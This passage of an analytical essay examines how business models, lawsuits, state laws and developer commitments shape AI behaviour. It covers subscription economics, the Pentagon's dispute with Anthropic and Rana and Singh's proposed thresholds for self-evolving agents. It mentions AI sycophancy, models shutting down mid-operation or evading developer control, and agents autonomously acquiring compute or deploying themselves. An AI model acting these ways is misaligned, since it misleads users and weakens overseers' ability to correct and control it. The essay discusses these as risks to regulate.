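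Under a flat subscription, idle conversation costs the developer money, but it can still raise profits because people tend to renew what they use often. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and talks to a model for 20 hours, at a computing cost of 10 cents an hour, so the company earns $18 a month. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average one stays for ten months and brings in $180. Doubling the hours would cut the monthly profit to $16, but the company would still earn more per subscriber overall if the renewal rate rose to just over 91%.

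Even a company without ads wants free users to come back, because they may subscribe. OpenAI's "Code Orange" push for more daily users, for example, came four months before its first ads.

Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong a conversation, but not the incentive to make people feel they need the product. GPT-4o's most devoted users, for example, were paying customers. A business contract based on payment for completed work would weaken both incentives, but such a contract is hard to write for advice about a marriage.

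### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop restrictions that other customers might welcome. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused the day before.

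President Trump then directed government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

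Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic afterwards, which didn't suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

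The dispute partly supports Cowen. The Pentagon penalized a supplier for insisting on limits, but its objection was to the developer's restrictions and didn't depend on showing that Claude itself was disobedient. "Any lawful use" lets the government decide, within the law, what the model may do. If the government decides badly, the harm comes from people, as Cowen predicted.

Cowen's proposed remedy, a large consumer sector to balance the military one, is harder to assess. Having many other customers presumably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. But the order to contractors, which Judge Lin also blocked, went well beyond the department's own purchases. A buyer that can forbid other companies to deal with a supplier has far more influence on a model's fitness than its spending alone would give it.

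Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, but even a much smaller loss would be hard for sympathetic consumers to offset. Replacing $200 million would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. It is also hard to tell how many subscribers, if any, joined out of sympathy, since new models and prices were changing demand for Claude over the same months.

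### What the law makes expensive

Lawsuits raise $\lambda$ most for harms with an identifiable victim and a record of what happened. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o can point to particular deaths and conversations. If months of agreement from a model made a user slightly more stubborn, both the user and their spouse would struggle to prove it.

Laws on companion chatbots also mostly deal with the worst cases. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An early draft also required operators to take steps to avoid encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that requirement, so a chatbot that pleads with a lonely adult to stay can comply with the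 final text. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill in Congress to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

State laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general models, focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since the same month, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

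The New York fine is small for the companies it covers. They have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first violation costs them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The reports and audits may matter more, because they give customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. In the simple model from the section on breeding, they raise the chance that somebody notices a harmful trait.

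These laws cover severe power-seeking much better than sycophancy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes a model that evades its developer's control. If sycophancy cost 100 million people $20 each, it would do $2 billion of damage without producing such an incident. The laws also largely let developers write the standards they must follow, whereas aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

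### Rules that developers set for themselves

A developer can refuse to release a model that fails the developer's own tests, even when no law covers the harm. OpenAI promised to do this for sycophancy and similar problems after the GPT-4o update. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. The month of the update, OpenAI had also removed mass manipulation from the risks in its framework for testing models before release. A promise to block a launch is easy to keep until a popular model fails the test, and if one does, outsiders usually won't hear about it.

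On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Critics doubt that this matters much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Less than two weeks before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organizers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral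 commitments to pause.

The February change is the stronger ground for criticism, because it shows that a company can withdraw a commitment before it has to give anything up for it. In Anthropic's defence, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a market where a lead lasts only months, and so is losing a Pentagon contract. The estimate of two to three days measures how much the delay slows dangerous AI, not whether Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer.

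Restraint can raise the average harm if customers move to less careful companies. Suppose a careful developer has 40% of the market and its rivals cause twice as much harm per user. If its harm per user is 1, the market average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. If new safeguards drive a quarter of its customers to those rivals, the average rises to 1.7 unless the safeguards also make its model less harmful. They would have to cut its harm per user by a third to keep the average at 1.6.

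This arithmetic is the usual argument for continuing to compete, and companies have an interest in believing it. The argument leaves out the possibility that rivals copy the safeguards, which costs them less once someone else has developed the methods. It also treats the loss of customers as fixed, but a law that applied to every large developer would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

### Thresholds for evolving agents

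Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They propose assessing five properties: whether the system can start new copies of itself; whether its prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist from one version to the next; whether it can vary those parts; whether rewards, engagement, market performance or evasion select among the variants; and how much access it has to the outside world. They cite Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

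Ordinary commercial models already have most of these properties, though people do the copying. A useful threshold would therefore have to depend on how much of the cycle runs without human approval. Some of the proposed release conditions reflect this by prohibiting agents from acquiring cloud computing autonomously or deploying themselves without supervision. Others would require signed variants that a developer can revoke, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules, which are easier to enforce than measured limits but give little warning that a system is nearing the threshold.

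The rules would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't revoke a file that strangers have copied.

For companies that regulators can reach, the most useful part of Rana and Singh's proposal may be the lineage records. Developers of high-impact agents would keep a history of their prompts, memories, merged models and reward models. Similar records for chatbots would let an auditor see when a company started training on user approval, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update, without waiting for the company to publish a post-mortem.
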